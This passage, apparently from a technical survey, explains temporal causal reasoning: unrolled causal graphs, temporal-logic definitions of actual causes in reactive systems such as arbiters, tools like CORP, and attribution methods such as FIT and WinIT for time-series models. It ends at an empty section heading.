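A causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another if the second variable's equation uses the first. An unrolled graph has a separate copy of every variable for every time step. For the monitor, arrows run from x(3) to s(3), from s(2) to s(3), and from s(3) to the alarm at minute 3, and the pattern repeats each minute. No arrow points back in time, so the graph has no cycles as long as the arrows within each step form no loop. Halpern's definition assumes a model without cycles, because the analyst can then solve the equations one at a time and get exactly one answer.

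An unrolled graph grows with the length of the run. If the equations never change, a summary graph can merge all the copies of each variable into one. The monitor's summary graph has three arrows: from reading to state, from state to alarm, and from state back to itself. *Temporal Causal Reasoning with (Non-Recursive) Structural Equation Models* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2025) also mentions an intermediate form, the window graph, which shows a few consecutive steps as a pattern for the rest. Researchers often use such graphs when trying to learn causal structure from recorded data.

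Merging the copies discards the lags. Suppose another monitor uses its state from two minutes ago:

s(t) = 0.5 s(t−2) + x(t).

The other monitor has the same summary graph as the original but behaves differently. On the readings 0, 1, 1, 0, the original sounds its alarm at minute 3 and the other monitor stays silent. On 0, 1, 0, 1, the original stays silent and the other monitor sounds its alarm at minute 4. Someone with only the summary graph could not tell which readings caused an alarm, or even whether one sounded.

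A summary graph also fails to distinguish a feedback loop from a cycle in which variables determine each other at the same moment. Suppose a heater is on exactly when the room is cold, and the room is warm exactly when the heater is on. If both rules hold at the same moment, they contradict each other, because a heater that is on makes the room warm, which means that the heater is off. If each rule takes effect one step later, the contradiction disappears. When the room starts cold with the heater off, the heater comes on, the room warms, the heater goes off, and the room cools, in a cycle that repeats every four steps. Both versions have the same summary graph, with arrows from heater to room and from room to heater. In the unrolled graph of the delayed version, the arrows zigzag between heater and room and always run forward in time, so every state of the heater has an earlier cause.

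### Choosing the time step and the memory

To unroll a model, an analyst has to choose how long each step lasts and how far back in time each equation's inputs can come from. Gladyshev and colleagues illustrate the first choice with an agent that needs eight hours for a task due by the end of Friday. A model that advances once a minute needs 480 steps for the task. A model that advances once a second needs 60 times as many, but can represent shorter events. The two models give the same results for when the agent starts and whether it meets the deadline, as long as the analyst matches the steps of the first to every sixtieth step of the second. A model with longer steps would be easier to compute, but it could put a cause and its effect, or two competing causes, into the same step.

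Equations need memory of earlier steps when effects take time to arrive. Suppose Suzy's rocks take two seconds to reach the bottle and Billy's take four. If Billy throws at second 0 and Suzy throws at second 1, her rock arrives at second 3 and his at second 4, so Suzy's throw is the cause even though Billy threw first. In Halpern and Pearl's time-indexed equations, each rock lands in the same step as its throw, so Billy's throw would be the cause. To include the flight times, the equation for the bottle has to depend on whether Suzy threw two seconds earlier and whether Billy threw four seconds earlier.

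A model with too short a memory can miss a cause. Suppose an analyst models the alarm monitor's state using only the last two readings, as x(t) + 0.5 x(t−1). This works if all readings are 0 or 1, because the alarm then sounds exactly when two high readings come in a row. But if the readings are 1, 0.8 and 1, the true state at minute 3 is 1.65 and the alarm sounds, whereas the short model gives 1.4 and no alarm. The minute-1 reading is a but-for cause of this alarm, since without it the state would have reached only 1.4. The short model misses this cause because it has no arrow from the minute-1 reading to the state at minute 3.

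Gladyshev and colleagues prove that any model with delays longer than one step has an equivalent in which every delay is one step. The equivalent model uses extra variables to carry old values forward, and its size grows at most with the square of the original's. For the monitor that uses its value from two minutes back, one extra variable p is enough, with p(t) = s(t−1) and s(t) = 0.5 p(t−1) + x(t). The extra variables have to carry all the information about the past that can still affect later values. Recording the position of only one rock in flight is not enough, because Suzy may throw a second rock before the first one lands.

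### Equations that transform whole histories

In an ordinary structural causal model, the equations turn one set of outside values into one set of results. Gladyshev and colleagues reinterpret the same equations as turning a history of outside values into a history of results. Their model starts from given values and computes every variable at each step from the values one step earlier.

A timeless model doesn't specify that the bottle stays broken. If its equation BS = ST or BT is reinterpreted in this way and Suzy throws two steps before Billy, the bottle breaks after her throw, is whole again at the next step, and breaks again after his. To keep it broken, the equation must also include the bottle's previous state. This adds an arrow from the variable to itself, which most work on actual causation forbids, but it causes no difficulty here because every arrow spans one time step.

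To state claims about such histories, they combine interventions with linear-time temporal logic, which computer scientists use to check how programs behave over time. This logic has expressions for "at the next step", "until" and "always", and an extended version adds "at the previous step" and "since". The combination is called CPLTL, for causal linear-time temporal logic with past. Each intervention in CPLTL specifies a time as well as a value.

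The main example is a drug that cures a patient only if given on two consecutive days. The recovery variable is 0 for ill, ½ after one dose and 1 for recovered. It falls from ½ back to 0 if no dose is given the next day, but once it reaches 1 it stays there. The table shows a run with doses on days 2, 4 and 5, and what one extra dose would change.

| Run | Dose, days 0–6 | Recovery, days 0–6 |
|---|---|---|
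| Actual | 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, ½, 0, ½, 1 |
| Extra dose on day 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, ½, 0, ½, 0, ½, 1 |
| Extra dose on day 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, ½, 1, 1, 1, 1 |

An extra dose on day 0 does not bring recovery any closer, but the same dose on day 1 brings it forward by three days. "Would another dose have helped?" therefore has no answer until someone specifies the day. In CPLTL, the claim about day 1 is

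[dose(1) ← 1] always (recovery = 1),

evaluated at day 3. The claim is true, while "always (recovery = 1)" without the intervention is false at day 3. Holding a variable at its actual value on a particular day is just another timed intervention, so an analyst can write Halpern's contingencies in the same notation.

A program can check whether such a formula is true even though "always" covers an endless future. The variables have finitely many values, so if the outside inputs eventually repeat, the whole run does too, and the program needs to examine only a finite part of it. Gladyshev and colleagues prove that the checking time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. However, they measure size by the full table of every equation's results, which at least doubles with each additional yes-or-no variable.

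The approach assumes that time comes in equal steps short enough to separate every cause from its effect. The alarm monitor would therefore need steps shorter than a minute, with separate steps for the reading, the state and the alarm. The approach also requires someone to supply the correct equations, including the delays.

### A model built from a robot's controller

For some systems, an engineer can get most of the equations from the controller. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) does this for behaviour trees, which control many robots and video-game characters. The leaves of a behaviour tree check conditions or perform actions, and each returns success, failure or "still running". Other nodes determine which leaves run. A sequence node runs its branches from left to right as long as they succeed, and a fallback node runs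 them from left to right until one doesn't fail. The robot goes through the tree repeatedly, and each pass is called a tick.

Love and colleagues' method gives every node one variable for whether it ran and another for its result. Nodes that perform actions also get a variable for the action chosen. The rules of the tree determine the arrows between these variables. In a sequence, for example, a node runs only if its left-hand neighbour succeeded. An engineer specifies which quantities each leaf reads and changes, and how the quantities in the robot's surroundings affect one another.

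A quantity that changes during a tick gets successive copies, as in an unrolled graph. If a node reads the battery level and then changes it, one arrow runs from the old level to the node's decision and another from the decision to the new level, so there is no cycle. Each step is the execution of one node, not a fixed number of seconds.

The method answers questions of the form "why this rather than that?" In one example, a robot shows people sequences of symbols to memorise, and a caregiver asks why it ended the exercise instead of repeating a sequence. The program reconstructs the recorded moment, changes only the variables upstream of the decision, one at a time, and recomputes what follows. The answer might be that the user's frustration was 0.8, and that at 0.7 or lower the robot would have repeated the sequence. If no single change produces the alternative, the program tries pairs,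 then larger combinations up to a set limit. With a follow-up question, the caregiver can trace the frustration back to an earlier tick.

To test the method, Love and colleagues changed one starting value in a simulation, found the first point at which the robot behaved differently, and used the method to explain the difference. The method passed if its explanations included the changed value. In 1,800 such comparisons with randomly generated trees, the change affected the robot's behaviour 687 times, and the method found the changed value in all 687. It also found the changed value in all 196 cases where behaviour changed in the memory exercise, whose tree has 33 nodes and whose causal model has 177 variables. These answers took about half a second on average.

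Two language models, phi4 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, did much worse on the memory exercise, although they received the same information as text. Their explanations included the changed value 6% to 53% of the time, depending on the model and the instructions. Both models are small, so the comparison doesn't show how well the strongest current models would do.

The perfect score shows that the search works when the causal model is right. In the memory exercise, the causal model contained the same rules as the simulated user, but nobody would have such a list for a real user. The test also allowed long lists of explanations, with almost ten on average and as many as 37. Love and colleagues have not yet tested whether people find the explanations useful. They also assume that the robot and its surroundings are deterministic.

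The search has no equivalent of Halpern's contingencies, because it changes every variable it selects and never holds one at its actual value. In the bottle example with the hits variables, no single change would save the bottle, so the search would move on to pairs and return Suzy's and Billy's throws together. This matters for behaviour trees because their fallback nodes are designed as backups. If a robot opens a door by the handle but would have opened it with a button had the handle failed, changing only the result of the first attempt would still leave the door open.

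The engineer may also forget to record that an action changes some quantity. The graph then lacks an arrow from the action to the quantity, so the search will never trace a later decision back to that action through that quantity.

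## How is a cause stated for a system that never stops running?

The causes so far have been short lists of events, such as a reading at minute 2 or a dose on day 1. Lists work well for runs that end. Network protocols, lift controllers and many circuits have no natural end and respond to inputs for as long as they run. Computer scientists call them reactive systems and treat each run as an infinite sequence, partly because people specify such systems with rules like "every request eventually gets an answer". No finite log can prove that a system has broken this rule, because the answer might still come.

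Suppose the alarm monitor gets a high reading every minute, forever. Each reading is either 0 (low) or 1 (high), and two high readings in a row set off the alarm, so it sounds from minute 2 onwards. No single reading or finite set of readings is a but-for cause of the alarm ever sounding, because later readings would set it off anyway. For the alarm to stay silent, at least one of every two consecutive readings would have to be low, forever. Any but-for cause is therefore an infinite set of readings, and there are infinitely many such sets.

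Programs that explain faults often highlight the causal events on the trace instead. Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues (2024) object in *Synthesis of Temporal Causality* that highlighting doesn't show how the events matter. On this trace, every high reading would be highlighted whether the device needs one high reading, two in a row, or one every minute.

### Causes as properties of a run

The alternative is to state the cause as a property that is either true or false of the whole run. Formally, a property is the set of all runs for which it is true. Linear-time temporal logic, combined with interventions in the previous section, builds properties from a few operators.

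| Property | What it means for the monitor's readings |
|---|---|
| next high | The reading one minute later is high |
| eventually high | Some reading, now or later, is high |
| always high | Every reading from now on is high |
| low until high | A high reading comes, and every reading before it is low |
| always eventually high | High readings never stop coming, so there are infinitely many |
| eventually always high | From some minute on, every reading is high |

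The cause of the monitor's alarm can then be written as the finite formula "eventually (high and next high)", which describes it better than an infinite list would.

Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Causality in Reactive Systems*, define causes of this kind. The cause C is a property of the system's inputs and the effect E is a property of its outputs. C is a cause of E on an actual run if:

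1. The actual run has both C and E.
2. For each of the closest input sequences without C, the system can avoid E, if necessary with parts of the run held at their actual values.
3. No stricter property, meaning one that is true of fewer input sequences, meets the first two conditions.

These are Halpern's three conditions, with properties in place of events. The word "closest" is needed because there are usually many ways to make a property false, and most change far more than necessary. Coenen and colleagues compare runs by their inputs. Roughly, one run is closer to the actual run than another if it changes only some of the inputs that the other changes.

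Their main example is an arbiter, a component that grants two clients access to a shared resource, one at a time. Engineers can generate an arbiter automatically from a specification that every request must eventually be followed by a grant. The result may be a spurious arbiter, which meets the specification by granting access to each client in turn, whether or not either has requested it. If both clients keep requesting access, its log can look normal.

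Whether "client 1 eventually makes a request" causes "client 1 eventually gets a grant" depends on what happens in the closest run without the supposed cause. In that run, client 1 makes no requests and client 0's requests are unchanged. The spurious arbiter still gives client 1 grants, so the requests did not cause them. A correct arbiter gives client 1 no grants in the same run, so under that arbiter the requests are the cause.

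The case is harder when client 1 makes two requests and gets one grant. The correct arbiter responds one step after a request but ignores a second request from client 1 while that client has the resource.

| Run | Client 1's requests, steps 1–3 | Client 1's grants, steps 1–3 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| First request removed | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| First request removed, step 3 reset | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
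| Second request removed | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |

Without the first request, the second request would have produced a grant at step 3, although it had no effect in the actual run. This is preemption, as with Suzy and Billy. Resetting step 3 to its actual state, with no grant, shows that the first request caused client 1 to eventually get a grant. If the effect is instead "client 1 gets a grant at step 2", the first request is a cause without any reset.

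The reset has to restore the arbiter's internal state as well as the visible grant. Otherwise the arbiter would behave from then on as if it had just given client 1 access. If several internal states produce the same output, the output doesn't determine which one to restore, so the analysis becomes less precise. An engineer can fix this by adding outputs that identify the state.

The four basic operators can't express every cause. Coenen and colleagues describe a device that, like this arbiter, ignores any input that arrives while it is responding to the last one. If an input arrives at every step, only every other input has an effect. With resets allowed, the cause of the device responding at all is "an input arrives at one of every other step". Linear-time temporal logic can't express whether a step is odd or even, so Coenen and colleagues use an extension that can. Finite automata, which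 are machines that read a sequence and accept or reject it, can also express such properties.

### When there is no closest run

Lewis's theory of counterfactuals assumes that, of any two possible worlds, one is closer to ours or they are equally close. Finkbeiner and Siber (2023), in *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics*, argue that this is unrealistic for a system's runs. They describe a lift in a three-storey building that repeatedly goes from the bottom floor to the middle and back. Replacing either its first or its second downward move with an upward one makes it go up twice in a row. The two resulting runs can't be ranked by closeness to the actual one, because each differs from it in a way the other does not.

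A claim about what would have happened therefore has to hold in all these directions. If the lift had gone up twice in a row at some point, it would have reached the top floor, whichever move was different. It *might* have been there after two moves, but only if the first downward move was the one that changed.

An infinite run can also have no closest alternative. Suppose client 1 requests access at every step and the correct arbiter gives it infinitely many grants. The natural cause is "client 1 makes infinitely many requests". In any run without this cause, client 1 stops requesting at some point. But a run in which it stops after a hundred requests is further from the actual run than one in which it stops after a hundred and one, and so on without end. Condition 2 requires every closest run to lack the effect. This is automatically true if there are no closest runs, so the condition would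 accept causes unrelated to the effect.

Coenen and colleagues avoided this by comparing only runs in which the supposed cause fails in the same way. A run in which client 1 stops after 100 requests is then not compared with one in which it stops after 101, so both count as closest. This works, but it complicates the similarity measure and slows the computation.

In 2024, Finkbeiner and colleagues repaired the definition by changing condition 2 instead. For every run without the cause, there must be a run at least as close to the actual one that lacks both the cause and the effect. This condition doesn't depend on there being a closest run, so the simple measure of similarity is enough. For deterministic runs, the repaired definition gives the same answers as the original if closest runs always exist.

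They also prove that the cause can be written in one line:

C = {ρ : every run of the system at least as close to the actual run as ρ has the effect E}.

The cause is the largest set of runs that all have the effect, where if a run is in the set, every run nearer to the actual run is in it too.

Suppose the monitor's readings are 0, 1, 1 and then 0 forever, and the effect is that the alarm eventually sounds. The readings 0, 0, 1, 1, followed by zeros, also set off the alarm, but this sequence is not in the cause. It differs from the actual readings at minutes 2 and 4, and changing minute 2 alone is a smaller change that prevents the alarm. The cause contains exactly the sequences with high readings at minutes 2 and 3, which agrees with the but-for test.

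If every reading is high, the same formula gives the cause as "eventually two high readings in a row". The monitor and the effect are the same in both cases, but the causes differ because the runs are different.

An effect on a given run has at most one cause in this sense. The cause may involve many events, since a single property can describe two readings that were both needed or two that would each have been enough. If the system is partly random and the same inputs could have led to a run without the effect, there is no cause among the inputs.

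### Computing a cause

Finkbeiner and colleagues implemented an algorithm based on the one-line formula in a tool called CORP. It takes a finite-state model of the system, an effect and an actual run, and returns an automaton that accepts exactly the input sequences in the cause. The run must eventually repeat, so that it has a finite description. Model checkers, programs that search a system for violations of its specification, usually report a violation as a run of this form. *TempoBench* (2025), a test of language models covered in a later section, uses CORP to compute its correct answers.

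The researchers first tried CORP on arbiters with one to four clients, all making requests at every step. The table shows the results for four clients, with a time limit of 60 seconds. The "older measure" is a more complicated similarity measure that guarantees a closest run.

| Arbiter | States | Effect | Cause | Older measure | Simple measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | 4 | Client 0 eventually gets a grant | None needed: true of every run | Over 60 s | 0.11 s |
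| Unfair | 6 | Client 0 never gets a grant | The favoured client always makes requests | Over 60 s | 0.11 s |
| Correct | 46 | Client 0 eventually gets a grant | Client 0 eventually makes a request | Over 60 s | 0.11 s |
| Correct | 46 | Client 0 gets infinitely many grants | Client 0 makes infinitely many requests | Over 60 s | 33.22 s |

The causes are the ones an engineer would expect, but CORP returned them as automata, and the researchers worked out the short descriptions by hand. The automaton in the last row has 214 states, although its meaning can be stated in five words. An engineer looking for an explanation would still have to translate the automaton into words.

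Another test used circuits that a neural network had designed from formal specifications. A model checker had found runs in which some of them broke their specifications. In one case, an output was supposed to switch on infinitely often if and only if input 2 stayed on until input 0 came on. The run that broke this rule was infinite, but CORP traced the violation to four input values in the first three steps. Input 0 was off at step 1, inputs 0 and 2 were off at step 2, and input 0 was on at step 3. Changing any one of these values would have given a run that met the specification.

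CORP also did well against CATS, an earlier tool that searches for a cause by trying different ways to fill the gaps in a template. CATS is guaranteed to find a cause only for effects whose sole temporal operator is "next". Both tools can also check a proposed cause. On one arbiter, the check took CATS 22.84 seconds and CORP 0.11 seconds, even though CORP computes the correct cause from scratch and compares it with the proposed one.

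Any tool of this kind may be unable to handle larger problems. Carelli, Finkbeiner and Siber (2025) prove in *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* that the number of states in the cause's automaton grows, in the worst case, exponentially with the size of the system and doubly exponentially with the size of the effect. A doubly exponential quantity such as 2^(2^n) is 16 when n is 2 and about 18 billion billion when n is 6. A better algorithm can't avoid this growth, because the automaton itself is that large. Engineers' specifications are usually much smaller than their systems, so the exponential growth with system size may matter more in practice.

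Carelli and colleagues also find that a cause is of the same kind as its effect for three kinds of effect: those that a finite part of a run can establish, such as "the alarm eventually sounds"; those that a finite part of a run can refute, such as "client 0 never gets a grant"; and those that require something to happen infinitely often. For the first kind, an investigator with a long enough log could therefore confirm that the cause was present.

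Other effects can have more complicated causes. Suppose a signal is always on, and the effect is "the signal never goes off, or it goes off and later comes back on". The cause is that the signal is on infinitely often. If it were on only finitely often, there would be a run at least as close to the actual one in which it stayed on for a while and then went off for good. No finite log could confirm or refute this cause, even though the effect never requires more than one return of the signal.

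Such causes complicate the rule that causes come before their effects. When an effect is stated using only the operator "next", the cause never needs to refer to a later step than the effect does. But as Carelli and colleagues point out, it makes no sense to say that "a happens infinitely often" comes before "b happens infinitely often", since each property depends on the entire run. In the correct arbiter, each grant still comes after the request that produced it, but a statement summarizing all the requests can't be assigned to a particular step.

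### What would have been enough?

An engineer may want to know what would guarantee the same outcome again, rather than what produced it this time. In *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems*, Frenkel and Rutman Moshe (2026) adapt two ideas from research on explaining neural networks to answer such questions. A sufficient reason is a set of input events from the run that guarantees the effect, whatever the other inputs are. It is minimal if no event can be left out without losing that guarantee. A contrastive explanation is a run without the effect, preferably one that differs as little as possible from the original.

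In the story of the broken bottle, Suzy's throw and Billy's are each a minimal sufficient reason for the shattering. Only the theory of actual causation identifies Suzy's throw as the one that broke the bottle.

Frenkel and Rutman Moshe's main example is a biased arbiter. It grants every request from user 1 immediately but grants user 2's requests only if user 1 has never made a request. If both users make requests at every step, user 1 gets every grant.

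- **User 2 never gets a grant.** User 1's request at the first step is a minimal sufficient reason, since it shuts user 2 out forever.
- **User 1 eventually gets a grant.** Each of user 1's infinitely many requests is a minimal sufficient reason. The closest contrastive explanation removes all of them, because any one that remained would produce a grant.
- **User 1 gets infinitely many grants.** No set of events is a minimal sufficient reason. Any infinite set of user 1's requests is enough, and it will still be enough with one more request removed.

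The last case resembles the problem of the missing closest run, and the solution is again to use properties. A temporal sufficient reason is a property of the inputs that is true of the actual run and guarantees the effect. "User 1 always makes requests" is one such reason, but "user 1 makes infinitely many requests" is the most general.

The most general sufficient reason and the actual cause can differ. In this run, the actual cause of user 2 never getting a grant is that user 1 made a request at the first step. The most general sufficient reason is that user 2 made no request before user 1's first one. This also covers runs in which user 2 never makes a request, so it doesn't help explain the outcome to a user 2 who made one at every step. The most general reason is the same for every run with the effect because it describes all the inputs that lead to that effect, so it describes the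 arbiter more than what happened in the run.

A sufficient reason also doesn't have to make a difference to the outcome. On the spurious arbiter, Frenkel and Rutman Moshe's program accepted "client 1 eventually makes a request" as a sufficient reason for a grant, whereas CATS rejected it as a cause. Both results were correct under their own definitions. Every run of the spurious arbiter includes a grant, so any property is sufficient for one. Requiring the most general reason solves this problem, because the most general reason here is the property that is true of every run.

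Checking a proposed sufficient reason, whether it is a set of events or a property, is PSPACE-complete, and so is checking that a contrastive explanation is minimal. A PSPACE-complete problem can be solved with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and it is at least as hard as any other problem that can be solved this way. Engineers routinely check whether systems meet temporal-logic specifications, which is a problem in the same class. Finding explanations can take more computation than checking them. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe's method for finding the most general temporal reason takes time exponential in the size of the effect's formula, and their upper bound for finding a minimal set of events is triply exponential.

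On small examples, their prototype found the most general reasons in about 12 to 13 milliseconds, while CORP took 72 to 81 milliseconds to find the actual causes. They warn against ranking the programs by these times, because the two solve different problems. The prototype also had its examples written into the code, so others can't yet use it on their own systems.

### When a delay is the cause

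All of these methods divide time into steps, but in a car's controller or a communication protocol, the length of a wait may matter as much as any action. *Counterfactual Explanations for MITL Violations* (Finkbeiner, Jahn and Siber, 2024) therefore treats waits as events that can be causes. MITL is a version of temporal logic that can express time limits, such as "within five seconds".

In their example, two components share a resource that they must never use at the same time. Once a component starts using it, it must continue for exactly 3 time units. The first component waits 1 unit and uses the resource from time 1 to time 4. The second waits 2 units and uses it from time 2 to time 5, so both use it between times 2 and 4.

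| Event | What happens if only this event changes | Actual cause? |
|---|---|---|
| First component waits 1 unit | With a long enough wait, it starts after the second has finished | Yes |
| Second component waits 2 units | With a wait of more than 4 units, it starts after the first has finished | Yes |
| First component starts at time 1 | Its next action makes it start at time 4, so they still overlap | Yes, with a contingency |
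| Second component starts at time 2 | Its next action makes it start at time 5, after the first has finished | Yes |

The third row is another case of preemption. Each component uses the same action to start and to stop using the resource. If the first component doesn't start at time 1, the action that should have stopped it at time 4 starts it instead. Under the but-for test, the first start is therefore a cause only in combination with a later event. If the result of the later action is held at its actual value, so that the component ends up not using the resource, the first start is a cause by itself.

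No one can test every alternative wait, because there are infinitely many. Finkbeiner, Jahn and Siber instead build a model in which the suspected wait can have any length, and have a model checker search it for a run without the overlap. They measure waits separately for each component, so changing one wait can also change the order in which the components act. An explanation that listed only the actions would miss two of the four causes, which may be the easiest to fix.

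### Choosing what may change

All these answers depend on which changes count as small and which inputs the analyst allows to change. The run in which the monitor's two high readings come one minute late is outside the cause of the alarm because the simple measure counts the delay as two changes, one at minute 2 and one at minute 4. An analyst could instead count a short delay as a single change, with no other run in between. The late run would then be part of the cause, and the cause would no longer specify the exact minutes. The definition does not specify which measure is right.

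*An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber, 2025) describes an auction in which the cause of a loss depends on whose actions may change. The price falls at every step, and the first to bid wins. Bidder 2 bids at step 2 and wins, while bidders 1 and 3 both bid at step 3. If only bidder 1's actions may change, the cause of bidder 1's loss is having made no bid at step 1 or step 2. If only bidder 2's actions may change, the cause is bidder 2's bid at step 2, since without it bidder 1 would have tied with bidder 3 and might have won. Bidder 1 can act only on the first explanation, but someone investigating bidder 2 would want the second.

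Bidder 1 may also be unable to work out the cause. If bidders see only their own bids and when the auction is open, bidder 1 can't tell whether bidder 2 bid at step 1 or step 2. If bidder 2 had bid at step 1, a bid from bidder 1 at step 2 would have been too late, so the only cause would have been bidder 1's failure to bid at step 1. Publishing all the bids would let bidder 1 identify the cause, but it would take away the other bidders' privacy.

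The most serious limitation is that all these methods need a formal model of the system. The auction study's program handled models with up to several thousand states, and the CORP experiments used random systems with up to 1,000 states. A controller with 40 internal yes-or-no variables can have about a trillion. Engineers can often simplify such a system before analysing it, but any cause they find is only as reliable as the simplification.

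Large neural networks are even harder to explain. In the test with faulty circuits, CORP could explain why a circuit broke its specification, because the circuit was a small formal object with known rules, but not why the neural network had designed it that way.

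## Which past inputs drove a model's prediction?

Even when a neural network is too large for these formal methods, anyone who can run it can change its input and see how the output changes. Hospital monitoring is a common test case. A network reads a patient's measurements hour by hour and updates its estimate of the risk of death. If the estimate jumps, a doctor may want to know which earlier measurements drove the jump. Researchers answer by giving each measurement at each time step an attribution score.

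The simplest way to get such a score is to remove one reading by replacing it, run the model again, and measure how much the prediction changes. Because this intervenes on the model's input and not on the patient, it can show that the risk estimate depended on a low blood pressure reading, but not that low blood pressure was making the patient worse.

### Why removing one reading is not enough

Suppose a model predicts a 0.8 probability of infection if any of the last three temperature readings is high, and 0.2 otherwise. The readings over four hours are 37, 39, 39 and 39 °C. Replacing any one of the high readings with 37 leaves the prediction at 0.8, because the other two are still high. The but-for test therefore gives each reading a score of zero, even though replacing all three high readings would lower the prediction to 0.2.

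Nearby readings in real time series often contain similar information, because a patient's temperature or heart rate, for example, usually changes gradually. A score for how much one reading influenced a prediction has to account for the information in the readings around it.

The result also depends on what replaces a removed reading. Setting a blood pressure reading to zero gives the model a patient unlike any in its training data, so its output may have little to do with how it makes predictions for real patients. In *What went wrong and when?*, Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020) instead trained a second network, called a generator, to produce plausible values from the series so far. They replaced the removed readings with samples from the generator and averaged the resulting predictions.

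### FIT: explaining a shift at one time step

Their method, FIT (Feature Importance in Time), starts from the change in the prediction when a new set of readings arrives. It then asks how much of that change one measurement would have produced without the others:

FIT score = total shift − unexplained shift.

The total shift is the distance between the new prediction and the previous one. The unexplained shift is the distance between the new prediction and the one the model would have made given the past, this measurement, and generated values for the other new measurements. FIT measures both distances with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they become more different.

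Suppose the estimated risk of death rises from 10% to 40%, a total shift of 0.31. If the new blood pressure reading alone would have raised the estimate to 30%, the unexplained shift is 0.02, so blood pressure scores 0.29. If the new heart rate alone would have left the estimate at 10%, it scores zero. A measurement that alone would have lowered the estimate to 5% scores −0.24.

Tonekaboni and colleagues tested FIT on simulated data in which a hidden state determined which of several series affected the outcome. A correct explanation had to identify the relevant series at the moment the state changed. FIT scored 0.171 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the next best method scored 0.041. The other methods often found the right series but not the right moment.

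FIT covers only readings that arrive at the same time step as the change in the prediction. Tonekaboni and colleagues left delayed effects for later work.

### WinIT: allowing for a delay

Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, took up delayed effects with a method called WinIT (Windowed Feature Importance in Time). To score a reading at time a for its effect on the prediction at a later time b, they remove a whole stretch of the same measurement, twice:

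I(S, a, b) = i(S, a to b) − i(S, a+1 to b).

Here S is the measurement, such as temperature, and i is how much the prediction at time b changes when generated values replace S over the given stretch of time. The two stretches differ only in whether they include the reading at time a. If a and b are the same, there is no second stretch, so the score is just the first term.

Leung and colleagues explain the formula with a toy example in which a signal at one time changes the prediction at a later time. To use invented numbers, suppose a spike at minute 3 raises the predicted probability of a fault at minute 5 from 0.1 to 0.9.

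| Reading scored | Change if removed from then to minute 5 | Change if removed from the next minute to minute 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 2, before the spike | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Minute 3, the spike | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Minute 4, after the spike | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For minute 2, both stretches include the spike, so the two changes cancel. For minute 4, neither stretch includes it. Minute 3 is the only minute for which the spike falls in the first stretch but not the second.

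The formula also deals with the repeated fever readings. Suppose the generator fills each gap by repeating the last temperature before it. If the analyst removes hours 2 to 4, the generator fills in 37 °C each time, and the prediction falls by 0.6. If the analyst removes only hours 3 and 4, the generator fills in the 39 °C from hour 2, and the prediction doesn't change. The first high reading therefore scores 0.6 and the later ones score zero.

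WinIT thus credits the reading that introduced the new information, even though the model could have made the same prediction from either of the later readings. This can confuse a reading's direct influence with its influence through later readings, a problem which the next section discusses.

One reading can affect several later predictions, so WinIT averages the reading's scores over a window of those predictions. The analyst has to choose a window at least as long as the longest delay that matters, and computing time grows in proportion to the window's length.

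### The delayed-spike experiment

Leung and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with three series of 80 steps and random spikes. In the original task, which came from the FIT paper, the correct label switches from 0 to 1 at the first spike in the first series and stays at 1. In the new version, the label switches two steps after that spike. In both versions, the method should identify only that spike, because everything else is irrelevant.

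They measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of a method's selected readings that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct readings that the method selects. With only one correct reading per series, the area depends only on where the method ranks that reading. The area is 1 for first place and 1/(2r) for any lower rank r, so fourth place out of 240 would give only 0.125.

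| Method | Label switches at the spike | Label switches two steps later |
|---|---|---|
| WinIT | 1.0 | 0.996 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.887 | 0.883 |
| FIT | 0.803 | 0.002 |
| Replacement with values drawn from the data | 0.944 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.378 | 0.421 |

With the delay, FIT ranked the correct reading 168th on average because of how its formula works. When the spike arrives, the prediction has not yet moved, so there is no shift to explain and no reading can score above zero. Two steps later the prediction jumps, but the spike is now part of the past that FIT takes as given, so any new reading added to that past seems to account for the jump.

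The delay makes little difference to DeepLIFT and integrated gradients because they trace the prediction's sensitivity back to every earlier input. Integrated gradients scores lower in both versions because it also highlights later spikes, which no longer affect the label.

These are small simulated tasks with one cause and a fixed delay well within WinIT's ten-step window. On the harder hidden-state task, WinIT scored only 0.26, while Dynamask, a 2021 method by Jonathan Crabbé and Mihaela van der Schaar, scored 0.278. Dynamask learns a mask over the inputs that marks each reading as important or not.

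Even that small lead depends on how the researchers handle ties. Dynamask's mask values are nearly all close to 0 or 1, so many readings share the same score. Without interpolation between the points of the precision-recall curve, Dynamask's result falls from 0.278 to 0.038, while WinIT's stays at 0.26.

### How masking can change the winner

With real patient data, nobody knows which readings a network relied on. Researchers therefore mask the readings that a method ranks highest and measure how much worse the network's predictions become. This test has the same problem as the methods it evaluates, because when one reading is masked, neighbouring readings still contain the same information.

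Leung and colleagues compared three ways of masking:

- **To the end.** The tester replaces the chosen reading, and every later value of the same measurement, with the value just before it.
- **Until the value changes.** The tester stops masking when the measurement has moved more than one standard deviation from the first masked reading.
- **A fixed number.** The tester follows the second rule down the method's ranking until the total number of masked readings reaches a set limit.

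Under the first rule, a method could do well just by picking early readings, because choosing hour 5 in a 48-hour record masks 44 values, while choosing hour 46 masks only three. Fixing the number of masked values removes the advantage of picking early hours, but it can penalise a method that finds information spread over many hours.

They tried all three masking rules on MIMIC-III, a database of about 40,000 intensive-care patients in Boston. The network predicted death from 28 hourly measurements, and the testers masked each patient's 50 highest-ranked readings. With masking to the end, FIT and two older removal methods beat the gradient methods, which tend to pick recent readings. With the other two rules, the order of the two groups changed. WinIT came first under all three rules.

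### TIMING: gradients with part of the past left alone

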